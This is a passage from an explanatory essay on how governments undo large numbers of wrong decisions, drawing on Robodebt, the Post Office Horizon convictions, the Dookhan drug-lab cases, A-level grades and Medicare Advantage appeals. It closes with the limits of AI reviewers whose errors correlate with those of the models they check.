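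The repair went better than this suggests. Part of the shortage came from government limits on student numbers. The government lifted these and the cap on medical places, and promised extra money for expensive subjects. UCAS's *Students supported to return to preferred choices* (2020) reported that by 11 September, 87% of the students who had lost their first choice and might now qualify for it had a place there, at their backup choice or at a comparable university. Fewer than 10% had no place.

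How much of this counts as reversal depends on what "comparable" means. UCAS included any university with similar or higher entry requirements, so a student who settled for one in a different city counts as a success. The share would be lower if only first choices counted.

Some students got the right place a year late. UCAS's *What happened to the COVID cohort?* identified 12,235 UK 18-year-olds who got into their first choice only after their grades were raised. Of these, 1,520 deferred to the following year, about 1,000 more than usual, although some may have preferred to wait out the pandemic. A deferred place also takes room that next year's applicants will want, and Donelan acknowledged that deferrals would create their own challenges.

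The case is fairly encouraging about reversing dependent decisions, but the conditions were favourable. The government acted after four days, a single service held all the applications, and ministers could create places by changing their own rules. If the government had waited until October, students would already have moved, signed leases and started courses.

### People who relied on a decision in good faith

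The students who kept their places had done nothing wrong, and the law often protects people in that position. If the mother had lost her flat, for example, the new tenants would usually have a right to stay. Many countries also limit how far an official body can reverse a decision after people have arranged their lives around it.

The US Supreme Court enforced such a restriction in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). DACA, a programme that began in 2012, let people who had come to the country as children apply for permission to work and for renewable two-year protection from deportation. About 700,000 people had used it. In 2017 the government concluded that the programme was unlawful and moved to end it. The Court set that decision aside by five votes to four, partly because the department had failed to consider that people had relied on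 the programme when they enrolled in degrees, started businesses and bought homes.

The Court did not decide that DACA was lawful, and the department could still have ended the programme after weighing people's reliance against its other concerns, perhaps with a longer transition. So this kind of protection makes an agency consider reliance but does not always prevent a reversal. It still slows any attempt to undo a whole class of decisions at once, and may rightly leave some of their effects in place.

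It can also set innocent people against each other. The mother has a good claim to the flat she lost, and so does the family now living in it. A housing office can satisfy both by finding another flat, much as ministers found extra university places. It could do this for one family or for fifty, but not for thousands, because a town does not have that many spare flats.

### Replacing Chinese models in American companies

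Organisations can come to depend on an AI model as well as on its decisions. Many American companies now use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, because they are cheap and work well. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), an article for the news site The Record, describes a report in which the Republican chairs of two US House committees warn that if these models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

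Any one company can switch to another model, but if the chairmen are right, all of them together cannot, at least not for years. Their text supports that timescale less strongly than the warning implies. In the foreword to the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the years and billions refer to replacing equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, for which Congress funded a $5 billion programme. The chairmen think AI is following the same pattern, but they write that replacing models "can take months of work".

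Evidence from the companies also suggests that switching would take months. DoorDash, a food delivery company that had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, told the committees that it would need about six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. It could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Companies with their own engineers could also switch simultaneously. The chairmen had a reason to stress the danger of waiting, because they were arguing for new restrictions and an American alternative.

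Their better argument is that dependence can be hidden. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. Until then, Cursor's customers, much like the bank with the tax bill, were relying on something whose origin they could not see.

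DoorDash's estimate also depends on there being a good replacement. The committees found that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility together, so if companies all switched at once, they might have to pay more or accept worse results. Most could probably still switch within months. The exceptions would be companies that don't know which model is in their products, and nobody has a reliable count of those.

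## Harm that grows before reversal, and lost trust

The longer a family waits for a clerk to restore its benefit, the more there may be to repair. In the first week, restarting the payments is probably enough. After five months, the family also needs the missed payments and may need help with a loan. After 20 months, it may have lost things that the agency cannot give back.

### Three kinds of harm

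Some harm stays about the same until someone repairs it. If the agency wrongly takes $900 from a family with savings, it can return the money with a little interest next month or next year, and the family ends up roughly where it would have been.

Other harm compounds, because existing damage causes more damage. Suppose a family replaces its lost $600 a month by borrowing at 3% a month. After five months it owes about $3,185, so a back payment of $3,000 leaves it $185 short. After 20 months it owes about $16,120, and a back payment of $12,000 leaves it $4,120 short, which is 22 times the shortfall after a wait only four times as long. Unpaid rent can grow in a similar way once a landlord adds fees and files for eviction, and an untreated illness can compound too. An agency can still repair much of this harm if it pays for the growth as well as the original loss, but someone has to work out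 that growth separately for each family.

The worst harm can no longer be repaired, as when a patient has died or a child has grown up somewhere else because the family lost its home. Compounding harm often becomes irreparable too. For example, a debt may grow until the landlord evicts the family and lets the flat to someone else.

All these families have lost the same thing on the day of the wrong decision. A planner who tests reversal by correcting one case the next morning will therefore see only harm that is easy to repair.

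### How many cases the clerks reach in time

In the running example, the agency makes 400 wrong decisions a day for 150 days, and its 50 clerks then correct 100 a day. Suppose half of the uncorrected, still-repairable cases become unrepairable every 300 days, and the clerks take the oldest first. The chance that an uncorrected case is still repairable when it is *a* days old is then 2^(−a/300).

Number the cases from 1 to 60,000 in the order in which they occurred. Case i happens on day i/400, and the clerks reach it on day 150 + i/100. Its age when they reach it is

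150 + i/100 − i/400 = 150 + 3i/400 days,

which rises evenly from 150 days for the first case to 600 for the last. The share that the clerks repair in time is the average chance over those ages:

(1/450) × ∫₁₅₀⁶⁰⁰ 2^(−a/300) da = [300/(450 ln 2)] × (2^(−1/2) − 2^(−2)) ≈ 0.44.

The clerks therefore repair about 26,400 cases in time, but the other 33,600 are already past repair when the clerks open the file. If someone had caught and corrected each mistake within a day, 99.8% of the cases would have been repairable, and only about 140 families would have suffered lasting harm.

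| Delay and staff | Wrong decisions | Repaired in time | Past repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 days, 50 clerks | 60,000 | 26,400 (44%) | 33,600 |
| 150 days, 100 clerks | 60,000 | 35,900 (60%) | 24,100 |
| 75 days, 50 clerks | 30,000 | 19,700 (66%) | 10,300 |

Doubling the staff spares about 9,500 families, but halving the detection delay spares about 23,300, because earlier detection results in fewer wrong decisions and lets the clerks reach each one sooner.

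The order in which the clerks take the cases matters less. If they started with the newest cases, they would repair about 47.5% in time, but the first families to lose their benefits would wait up to 750 days. If the clerks could tell at a glance which cases were past repair and set them aside, they would repair 56% and finish in about 336 days. The families whose cases were set aside would have lost the most and would still need compensation.

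The 300-day figure is an assumption, and real harm is unlikely to follow such a smooth curve. Evictions might cluster after two or three missed rent payments, while a family with savings or helpful relatives might never lose anything irreplaceable. If only one family in ten were at risk of permanent harm, about 3,400 families would suffer it. That is a much smaller number, but still far more than we would expect from testing single cases.

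### How Robodebt turned a year's pay into debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused all three kinds of harm, and courts and inquiries have documented it in unusual detail. Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services used an automated process to look for social security overpayments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, made 57 recommendations for preventing a repeat.

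Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The department's computer spread the recorded earnings evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference. If the person could not explain it or did not reply, the department demanded money back.

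Suppose a woman earns 1,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. Her annual pay of $13,000 averages $500 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden $500 in every fortnight on benefits. To clear her name, she needs old payslips. These may be from a job she left years ago, since the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that the department pursued supposed overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year.

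Income averaging works well enough for people with a steady job all year, but few of them claim benefits. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert witness to the Royal Commission, points out that averaging fails students in particular, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The department unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of roughly $2,000 each, by taking money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts and by using private debt collectors. These figures come from Beach (2026), *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement.

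Robodebt used a simple fixed rule rather than a trained model, so, like the Dutch scandal, it is better evidence about delayed repair than about how AI systems fail. Anyone who read the rule could see what was wrong with it, so a similar flaw inside a trained model might well take longer to diagnose.

### Warnings that came before the first debt

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. Policy staff there added that debts worked out this way might be wrong. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. But the version that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

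By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated it and concluded in April 2017 that it complied with law and policy. In a March 2026 report, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had intentionally misled the policy department in 2015 while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

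The Administrative Appeals Tribunal also rejected averaging in many individual cases but, as with the British carers, these rulings did not end the practice for everyone else. The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, shortly after its most senior legal adviser concluded that aspects of the method were unlawful.

The detection delay was therefore about four years and four months, even though the first warning came before the first debt. More checks on individual files would have done little to shorten the delay, because people in the government already knew about the problem and did not act. Beach quotes the Royal Commission's view that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" were apparent by the beginning of 2017, almost three years before it ended.

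The government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme. On the day of the Royal Commission's report, Minister Shorten cited the commission's estimate that the scheme had instead made a net loss of about $565 million, according to the Department of Social Services' transcript, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. By June 2026, the scheme had cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

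### Refunds in 2020, compensation until 2028

In 2020 the government decided to cancel all debts based even partly on averaging and to refund the money it had collected on them. This was a quick way to end the direct financial loss without requiring each person to win an appeal, but the debts were only part of the harm.

A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, led to a settlement of a further $112 million. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) approved the settlement and declared the debts invalid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax data. At the time, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a massive blunder was more likely.

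The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants applied in 2024 to reopen the settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more. Of this, $475 million is for compensation, up to $60 million for running the scheme and up to $13.5 million for legal costs. The court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026.

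People can now choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The fixed payment is $1,750 for most people who lost money to an unlawful debt. It is $1,000 for people who can show some other loss but who paid nothing, or turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid. An individual assessment can bring much more, including up to $20,000 for distress resulting from a financial loss and up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness.

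According to *New robodebt class action settlement*, a Services Australia page updated in October 2026, fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments for individually assessed claims should start in mid-2028. Someone who lost a job or a home because of a debt raised in 2015 may therefore wait 13 years for compensation, although the government refunded the debt itself much sooner.

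### Deaths and other consequences

The direct losses are well established. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* quotes the Royal Commission as noting that people borrowed money, drew down their pension savings or used credit cards to pay debts they did not owe. BBC's *Robodebt* reports that others sold their cars. For people who borrowed, the harm kept growing until they paid off the loan, which could be long after the department closed their case.

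The Royal Commission also found that the debts contributed to the suicides of two young men, and was confident there had been others. The evidence supports saying that Robodebt contributed to some deaths, but nobody has a reliable count. Suicide usually has more than one cause, and the government settled without admitting liability, so no trial tested the individual claims. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), a close relative can claim for a psychiatric illness if the debt "materially contributed" to the death and the death materially contributed to the illness. A debt can meet that standard without being the main cause of the death.

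Officials had treated the deaths as isolated cases. According to the Royal Commission, quoted in Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*, each death may have led to an internal review of that case, but none led either department to review the scheme.

Some people with unlawful debts had in fact been overpaid. When officials recalculated some debts from actual earnings, they found that the person owed at least as much as the department had already taken. These people still faced an unlawful demand, and some suffered distress. But the 433,000 figure includes them, so it overstates how many people would have owed nothing under a proper calculation.

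### People who never ask for a remedy

Unless an agency can find its own mistakes, people have to ask for a reversal, and most people who receive an unfavourable decision don't ask. The best recent figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the American government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Some treatments need the insurer's approval in advance, and some insurers use AI to help review the requests.

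Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, or about 470,000. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed, or about 380,000.

If the 3.6 million unchallenged denials were equally weak, appeals would have changed another 2.9 million of them, but that estimate is very likely too high because people are more willing to appeal when they have a strong case. Some appeals also succeed because they supply a missing document, which does not mean that the insurer misjudged the original request. But if just one in ten of the unchallenged denials would have been overturned on appeal, that would be about 360,000, nearly as many as the appeals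 overturned.

Newer figures cover 2025 but leave out how many people appealed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of the appealed denials of non-urgent requests. The fall from 80.7% may not be a real change, since the newer figure excludes smaller insurers and urgent requests. In Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, private insurers overturned 47%. One possible reason for the gap is that Medicare Advantage insurers reconsider denials more carefully because an independent body automatically reviews any they uphold.

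The figures don't show how often distrust is one of the reasons people don't appeal. A patient may also be too ill, not know how to appeal, or agree with the insurer. The share of denials that people appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS, which suggests that the rate depends a good deal on the insurer's procedures and patients.

People who distrust the agency also have less reason to fill in its forms, because they expect it to ignore them. *Accountability and justice*, the report of an earlier inquiry into Robodebt, drew on the experience of those harmed by the scheme and found that it had undermined people's "willingness to engage with and trust government services". Many had also found the process hard to use. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not respond to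 the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress.

The first Robodebt settlement did not require people to register, but the new one does, and only about 34.4% of those eligible registered. Beach thought the low figure gave no clear signal, so it may not reflect lasting distrust. The settlement's wide publicity should have raised the number, but many of the people it covers struggle with any kind of official procedure.

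Low take-up also leaves more cases past repair, even if the clerks keep up with the applications. Suppose the benefit agency asks its 60,000 families to apply for correction, and a third apply, spread evenly over the 150 days. The clerks clear all 20,000 applications in 200 days. With the same repair windows as before, they reach 67% of the applications in time, or about 13,400 cases. That is 22% of the 60,000, compared with 44% if the agency had corrected every file.

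### People who stop believing correct decisions

Lost trust can also increase the clerks' work. In the running example, the model stopped 240,000 benefits over 150 days, 60,000 of them wrongly. Once this becomes public, anyone who receives a letter stopping their benefit has good reason to think the decision has a one in four chance of being wrong. The agency may fix the flaw the next day, but families can't easily check that it has.

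Suppose the repaired model then correctly stops 1,200 benefits a day. If 1% of those families appeal, the clerks receive 12 appeals a day. If distrust raises the share to 10%, they receive 120. If each appeal takes as long as a correction, the 50 clerks can no longer keep up, and the wronged families wait while clerks confirm correct decisions. If confirming a decision takes only a tenth as long as correcting one, the appeals use 12% of the clerks' capacity, a manageable burden.

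Distrust can therefore stop wronged people from appealing while leading others to appeal decisions that were correct. An agency that judges its performance by the number of appeals could easily misread both changes.

This disbelief is often reasonable. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that distrust is central to explaining public conflicts over risk, and that these conflicts do not come from ignorance or irrationality. Slovic also found that bad events at nuclear power plants affected people's reported trust much more than good ones did, and proposed an asymmetry principle, that trust is much easier to destroy than to create.

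In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that bad events had the larger effect. They also examined how far existing beliefs could explain this, since someone who already dislikes a technology may take bad news about it more seriously.

Both studies relied on self-reported trust, and neither concerned a wrong decision about the person answering. Someone who has lost a month's income to a computer error might react more strongly than a survey respondent, or might care only about getting the money back. The Robodebt inquiries offer more direct evidence, mostly testimony from people the scheme had harmed. This evidence establishes that some of them lost trust, but it doesn't measure how far trust fell across the population.

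### Evidence that trust can last or return

The asymmetry has limits. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys about the nuclear power and food industries, in which people's judgments depended on how much they had already trusted the industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad. The paper calls this the perseverance of trust. An agency with a long record of fair decisions may therefore survive one bad error better than an agency that people already dislike. But agencies that stop benefits and collect debts often start with little trust.

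People may also come back after giving up on a remedy. Of those who registered for the new Robodebt settlement, 531 had earlier opted out of the class action, and the court let them rejoin. They are a tiny share of about 125,000 claimants, and the larger sums on offer may have mattered more to them than renewed faith in the process. Low use of a remedy can also rise over time. In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024.

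An agency can probably help by being open about its mistakes. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, write that over 50 years of research suggests people place more trust in those they see as knowledgeable, honest and similar to themselves. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme similarly recommended that, where the government automates decisions, it should explain in plain language how the process works, publish the rules for experts to examine and give people a clear way to seek review.

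This evidence makes permanent distrust look less inevitable than the asymmetry principle alone would imply, but it does not prove that trust recovers fully after a large automated error. The surveys did not follow wronged people through a correction, and the return of a few hundred claimants is weak evidence about everyone else.

### Whether money makes people whole

One objection is that a wealthy government can always compensate the people it harms. Courts put a price on injury and distress every day, and a large enough payment may leave the person no worse off. On this view, missing a decision's repair window only makes the decision expensive.

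For many people this is nearly right. Someone who paid a $300 debt from savings and got it back with interest has little left to complain about except the worry and the insult. Beach expected a significant majority of claimants to choose the fixed payment, probably because many have modest losses. Others may have larger losses they can't prove, or may be tired of filling in forms.

But paying the right amount takes time and skilled work, both of which were already scarce. A fixed sum is quick because nobody has to find out what each person lost, so it is too much for some and far too little for others. An individual assessment can come closer to the real loss, but it needs evidence, an assessor and often a doctor, which is why those payments will not start until 2028. Administration may cost up to $60 million, or about 13 cents for every dollar of compensation.

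Repaid money also arrives too late for some of its most important uses. If a family needs $1,800 in March to pay the rent and keep its flat, it will already have moved by the time the agency repays the money with interest a year later. The family can then use the money to pay off part of a debt. To make up for the move, the agency would have to pay much more than it withheld, and the children would still have changed schools.

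Nobody can compensate a person who has died, but the Robodebt settlement lets the estate claim for the losses the person suffered and for reasonable funeral costs. Two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving Robodebt notices spoke at the hearing in June 2026. Beach approved the settlement as fair and reasonable, but wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering the scheme had caused.

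## When many decisions can be undone at once

So far, the benefit agency's clerks have corrected one file at a time. But all 60,000 mistakes came from treating a yearly bonus as monthly pay, so a programmer could write one rule to correct them. For every benefit the model stopped during the 150 days, the rule would divide any bonus by twelve and recalculate the family's income. If the family qualified, the rule would restart the benefit and pay the arrears. A computer could apply the rule to all 240,000 stopped benefits overnight.

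This is bulk reversal, which means undoing a whole group of decisions by one rule or act, without examining each case. Suppose 15 people need ten days to write, test and approve the rule, or 150 days of work in total. Clerks need half a day per file, so the rule saves work whenever an error affects more than 300 families. For 60,000 families, it takes about a minute of staff time each instead of four hours, and the last family gets its money after 11 days instead of 600. In general, if a rule takes F hours to prepare and c hours per case, and correction by hand takes k hours per case, bulk reversal takes less work when the number of cases is above

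F/(k − c).

An error ten times as large would take hardly any longer to fix. No single rule could correct unrelated mistakes, so the agency might be better off with a model that makes 60,000 identical mistakes than with clerks who make 30,000 different ones.

Governments have reversed many decisions at once. British ministers replaced the A-level algorithm's grades after four days, and Australia refunded Robodebt payments without making each person appeal.

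### What one rule needs

Bulk reversal depends on complete records, because the rule can't divide a bonus that the agency never stored.

The agency also needs a test that identifies the affected cases. If it can't tell which files contain a bonus, it could restart all 240,000 stopped benefits. All the wronged families would get their money back at once, but so would 180,000 families who don't qualify, at $600 a month each. Paying those 180,000 would cost $108 million a month until clerks had rechecked the files. An agency might reasonably accept this for a month or two, but probably not for a year.

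The remedy has to be the same for everyone, or at least follow from one formula. Arrears can be calculated this way because the file records the monthly amount and the date the benefit stopped. The formula can't repair losses that the file doesn't record, such as a family borrowing at 3% a month or losing its flat.

Finally, somebody needs the authority to reverse the decisions without individual hearings. That authority is easier to get when the reversal only gives people something. If the model had wrongly granted 60,000 benefits, a rule could calculate what each family owed, but the families would have a strong claim to be heard before the agency took the money back. Robodebt showed the danger of demanding repayment based on a calculation.

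Even when an agency meets all four conditions, the rule itself can contain a shared error. Dividing by twelve is wrong for a quarterly bonus, and the computer would repeat that mistake in every such file. The agency can reduce this risk by having clerks check a few hundred of the rule's results before any money goes out.

### The Post Office convictions

Horizon was the accounting software in British post offices. Its faults made money appear to be missing from branches, and the standard contract made the subpostmasters who ran them responsible for any shortfall (House of Lords Library, 2024). Courts convicted hundreds of subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting.

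The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon had been unreliable, but each convicted person still had to appeal. On 23 April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions after years of investigation by the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which examines possible miscarriages of justice (*39 Convictions Quashed in Post Office Cases*). The total reached 100 on 1 February 2024 (Post and Parcel, *Post Office Horizon Scandal*, 2024). The courts had overturned at most 61 more convictions in 33 months, or fewer than two a month.

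A single appeal could be much quicker than that. The three people the court cleared on 1 February had appealed within the previous two weeks. Most of the others had not appealed, and the Post Office was still encouraging them to come forward.

Parliament removed the need to appeal by passing the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024*, which quashed convictions in England and Wales "on a blanket basis" on 24 May 2024. Its five conditions cover the date and type of the offence, whether the person was working in a post office business, whether the alleged offence was connected with that work, and whether the branch had Horizon at the time. Officials could apply these conditions without a hearing because none of them depends on whether Horizon's figures were wrong in that person's case.

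The Act took effect in one day, but nobody had a full list of the people it had cleared. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2024) reports that officials had assessed 459 people by the end of September 2024. By mid-May 2025 they had assessed 988 and found 605 with at least one quashed conviction, according to *Quashed convictions management information* (2025). The records came from several public bodies and didn't always agree. Of the 944 records supplied by the Post Office and the Crown Prosecution Service, 40 lacked details such as a full name or date of birth, so officials couldn't trace the convictions. By October 2025 the ministry had identified 611 people and notified 574 of them, according to a ministerial letter summarised in the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026).

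This was still far better than the alternative. At the earlier pace, the courts would have needed about 27 years to clear 605 people.

### Who was left out, and who may have been guilty

A rule simple enough to apply without hearings will exclude some people who deserve its help. The Act left out anyone whose case the Court of Appeal had already considered. The ministry found 19 people whose only convictions were excluded for this reason. Someone who had appealed early and lost therefore stayed convicted, even though the Act cleared people with similar cases who had never appealed.

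The Act also left out Scotland, which passed its own Act. By February 2026, officials there had assessed 100 cases and identified 64 quashed convictions, according to the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* (2026).

The Act covers only cases that the Post Office or the Crown Prosecution Service brought. It excludes about 100 other subpostmasters whom the benefits department prosecuted (Flinders, 2026, *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*). The government promised a review of the department's cases in February 2025 but had not appointed a reviewer by 26 November 2026, according to the UK Parliament motion *Prosecutions of postmasters review* (2026). People convicted on evidence from Capture, an older Post Office program, still have to appeal. *Post Office Capture appeal objections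 not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that the Post Office was raising objections in June 2026.

The opposite objection is that the Act cleared some guilty people. Kevin Hollinrake, then the minister responsible for the Post Office, accepted this risk when he told Parliament about the plan in January 2024. Nobody knows how many guilty people were cleared, because the Act was designed to avoid finding out. As a rough guide, the courts had already dealt with the cases of 120 people on the ministry's list, of whom 101 had won and 19 had not. But people with strong cases may have appealed first, and losing an appeal doesn't prove guilt when the evidence is this poor.

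Some lawyers worried more about the precedent. The Solicitors Journal's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill will do little* called Parliament's direct overturning of criminal convictions an unprecedented constitutional shift. A legislature that can clear hundreds of people without a hearing could use the same power to clear its friends. That risk is a good reason to keep such acts rare, but if they are rare, officials can't count on one the next time a system fails.

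### Compensation for Horizon's victims

Paying compensation has taken longer than overturning convictions. The government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) reports that £1,666 million had gone to over 13,300 claimants by that date, most of whom had lost money to false shortfalls but had no conviction. By October the total had passed £1.7 billion, and 87% of claims were settled. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that wrongly prosecuted postmasters have until summer 2027 to apply.

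Fixed sums helped a great deal. People with quashed convictions can take £600,000 without proving their losses, and the scheme for them had settled 505 of its 535 full claims by the end of July. It had also inherited 40 claims made by people whom the courts had cleared one by one, and had settled only six of them. These 40 are probably among the hardest, since many easier claims had settled before the transfer.

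Neither the Act nor the money could undo all the harm. In *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, Hyde (2026) lists imprisonment, bankruptcy, family breakdown, homelessness and at least seven suicides. Hyde also describes a slow, adversarial claims process that prolonged the victims' suffering.

### A chemist and more than 20,000 drug cases

In the American case, Annie Dookhan began working in 2003 at a Massachusetts state laboratory that tested suspected drugs for criminal trials. In 2012 she admitted that for two to three years she had grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few and reported results for all of them. She had also turned some negative samples positive. Her work affected as many as 40,000 cases.

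Dookhan could not say which samples she had tested properly, so no one could pick out the wrong results. In 2014 the state's highest court responded by ruling that people who had pleaded guilty after she signed the drug certificate could treat her misconduct as proven when they asked to withdraw the plea. They still had to show a reasonable probability that they would have gone to trial if they had known about the misconduct. In 2016 the court let people convicted at trial treat her misconduct as proven too.

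Very few defendants tried to have their convictions overturned. In September 2016 prosecutors sent them about 21,000 letters, and the post office returned 5,767. The envelope named a claims company in Philadelphia, and the Spanish version translated "vacate" with a word that means moving out of a building. By late October, defendants had filed 20 requests to overturn a conviction. After five years, the courts had dealt with fewer than 2,000 cases, and more than 20,000 people were still waiting.

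In *Bridgeman vs. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court weighed two proposals. The defendants' lawyers wanted a "global remedy", in which the court would overturn every affected conviction and either bar new trials or give prosecutors a year to hold them. They argued that the state didn't have enough public defenders to handle the cases separately. The prosecutors wanted to carry on as before, and thought the low response showed that most defendants didn't want to reopen their cases.

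The court rejected the prosecutors' proposal because the letters were inadequate and a drug conviction does lasting damage. Convicted people can be deported, and they can lose jobs, housing and student aid long after they leave prison.

The court also rejected the global remedy. Barring new trials for everyone went too far, because in many cases prosecutors could retest the drugs and the defendant could get a fair trial. A bar would also be unfair to people who had already won a new trial and been convicted again. Overturning the convictions but allowing new trials would expose people to a prosecution they had not chosen to risk. Yet the court accepted that a remedy "perfect in theory is not perfect in fact" if it takes too long.

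The court made prosecutors justify each conviction they wanted to keep. Within 90 days, they had to list the cases they would dismiss. For every other case, they had to certify that they could prove the charge again without Dookhan's evidence. The remaining defendants would get a better letter and a lawyer, and if there were too few lawyers, a judge could dismiss their cases.

Justice Hines, who dissented in favour of the global remedy, thought it highly unlikely that prosecutors could review 24,000 cases in 90 days. The prosecutors filed their lists on the last day, 18 April 2017, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Declaratory Judgment* (2017) put the lists into effect. This ended more than 20,000 drug cases, at roughly 200 times the earlier pace.

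The court had formally kept case-by-case review, but it changed the default. A conviction that would previously have stood unless the defendant challenged it was now thrown out unless a prosecutor defended it. The benefit agency could similarly restart every doubtful benefit on a set date unless a clerk had confirmed that the family didn't qualify.

Prosecutors had little to lose by giving up these cases. By one analysis, about 62% were for possession alone, and nearly all the defendants had finished their sentences. Prosecutors would surely have fought harder to keep 20,000 murder convictions. But the dismissals also achieved less because most of the punishment was already over. Hines wrote that "the years spent incarcerated cannot be restored to these defendants."

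### Whether AI can supply the missing reviewers

Bulk reversal works badly when cases differ, and individual review is slow because it needs people. An AI reviewer might avoid both problems. If a model can reread a file in a minute, a hundred copies could reread the files for all 240,000 stopped benefits in 40 hours. They could read pay slips in different layouts, write to a family in its own language to ask for a missing document, and explain each result. Human reviewers make serious mistakes too, as the Dutch compensation scheme showed.

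Current models are probably good enough for much of this work. The best model tested in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) answered 90.5% of multiple-choice legal questions correctly, and reading a pay slip is usually easier. Suppose an AI reviewer is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the first model's. It would restore 54,000 of the 60,000 wrongly stopped benefits, but it would also restart 18,000 that the agency had stopped correctly. Clerks could then concentrate on the cases where the reviewer's confidence was lowest.

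But the reviewer may misread the same files that the first model misread. If it also mistakes a yearly bonus for monthly pay in three out of four of these cases, it restores only 15,000 benefits and confirms 45,000 wrong decisions. A general accuracy test would hardly reveal this, because the bonus cases are 2% of all decisions and getting three-quarters of them wrong lowers the reviewer's overall score by only 1.5 percentage points.

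Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They used answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

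The researchers also had some models grade others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer. A benefit agency that used one model to check another's decisions could overrate the accuracy of those decisions for the same reason.

People taking the same test would also share mistakes more often than chance predicts, because some wrong answers are usually more tempting than others. The measure also starts from questions that both models got wrong, so a high figure doesn't guarantee that the reviewer often fails when the first model has failed, which is the rate the agency needs to know.

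The Colombian study is closer to the agency's problem. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best model alone. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The agency would therefore gain little from letting several models vote, but it could learn a lot by sending a clerk any file on which they disagree.

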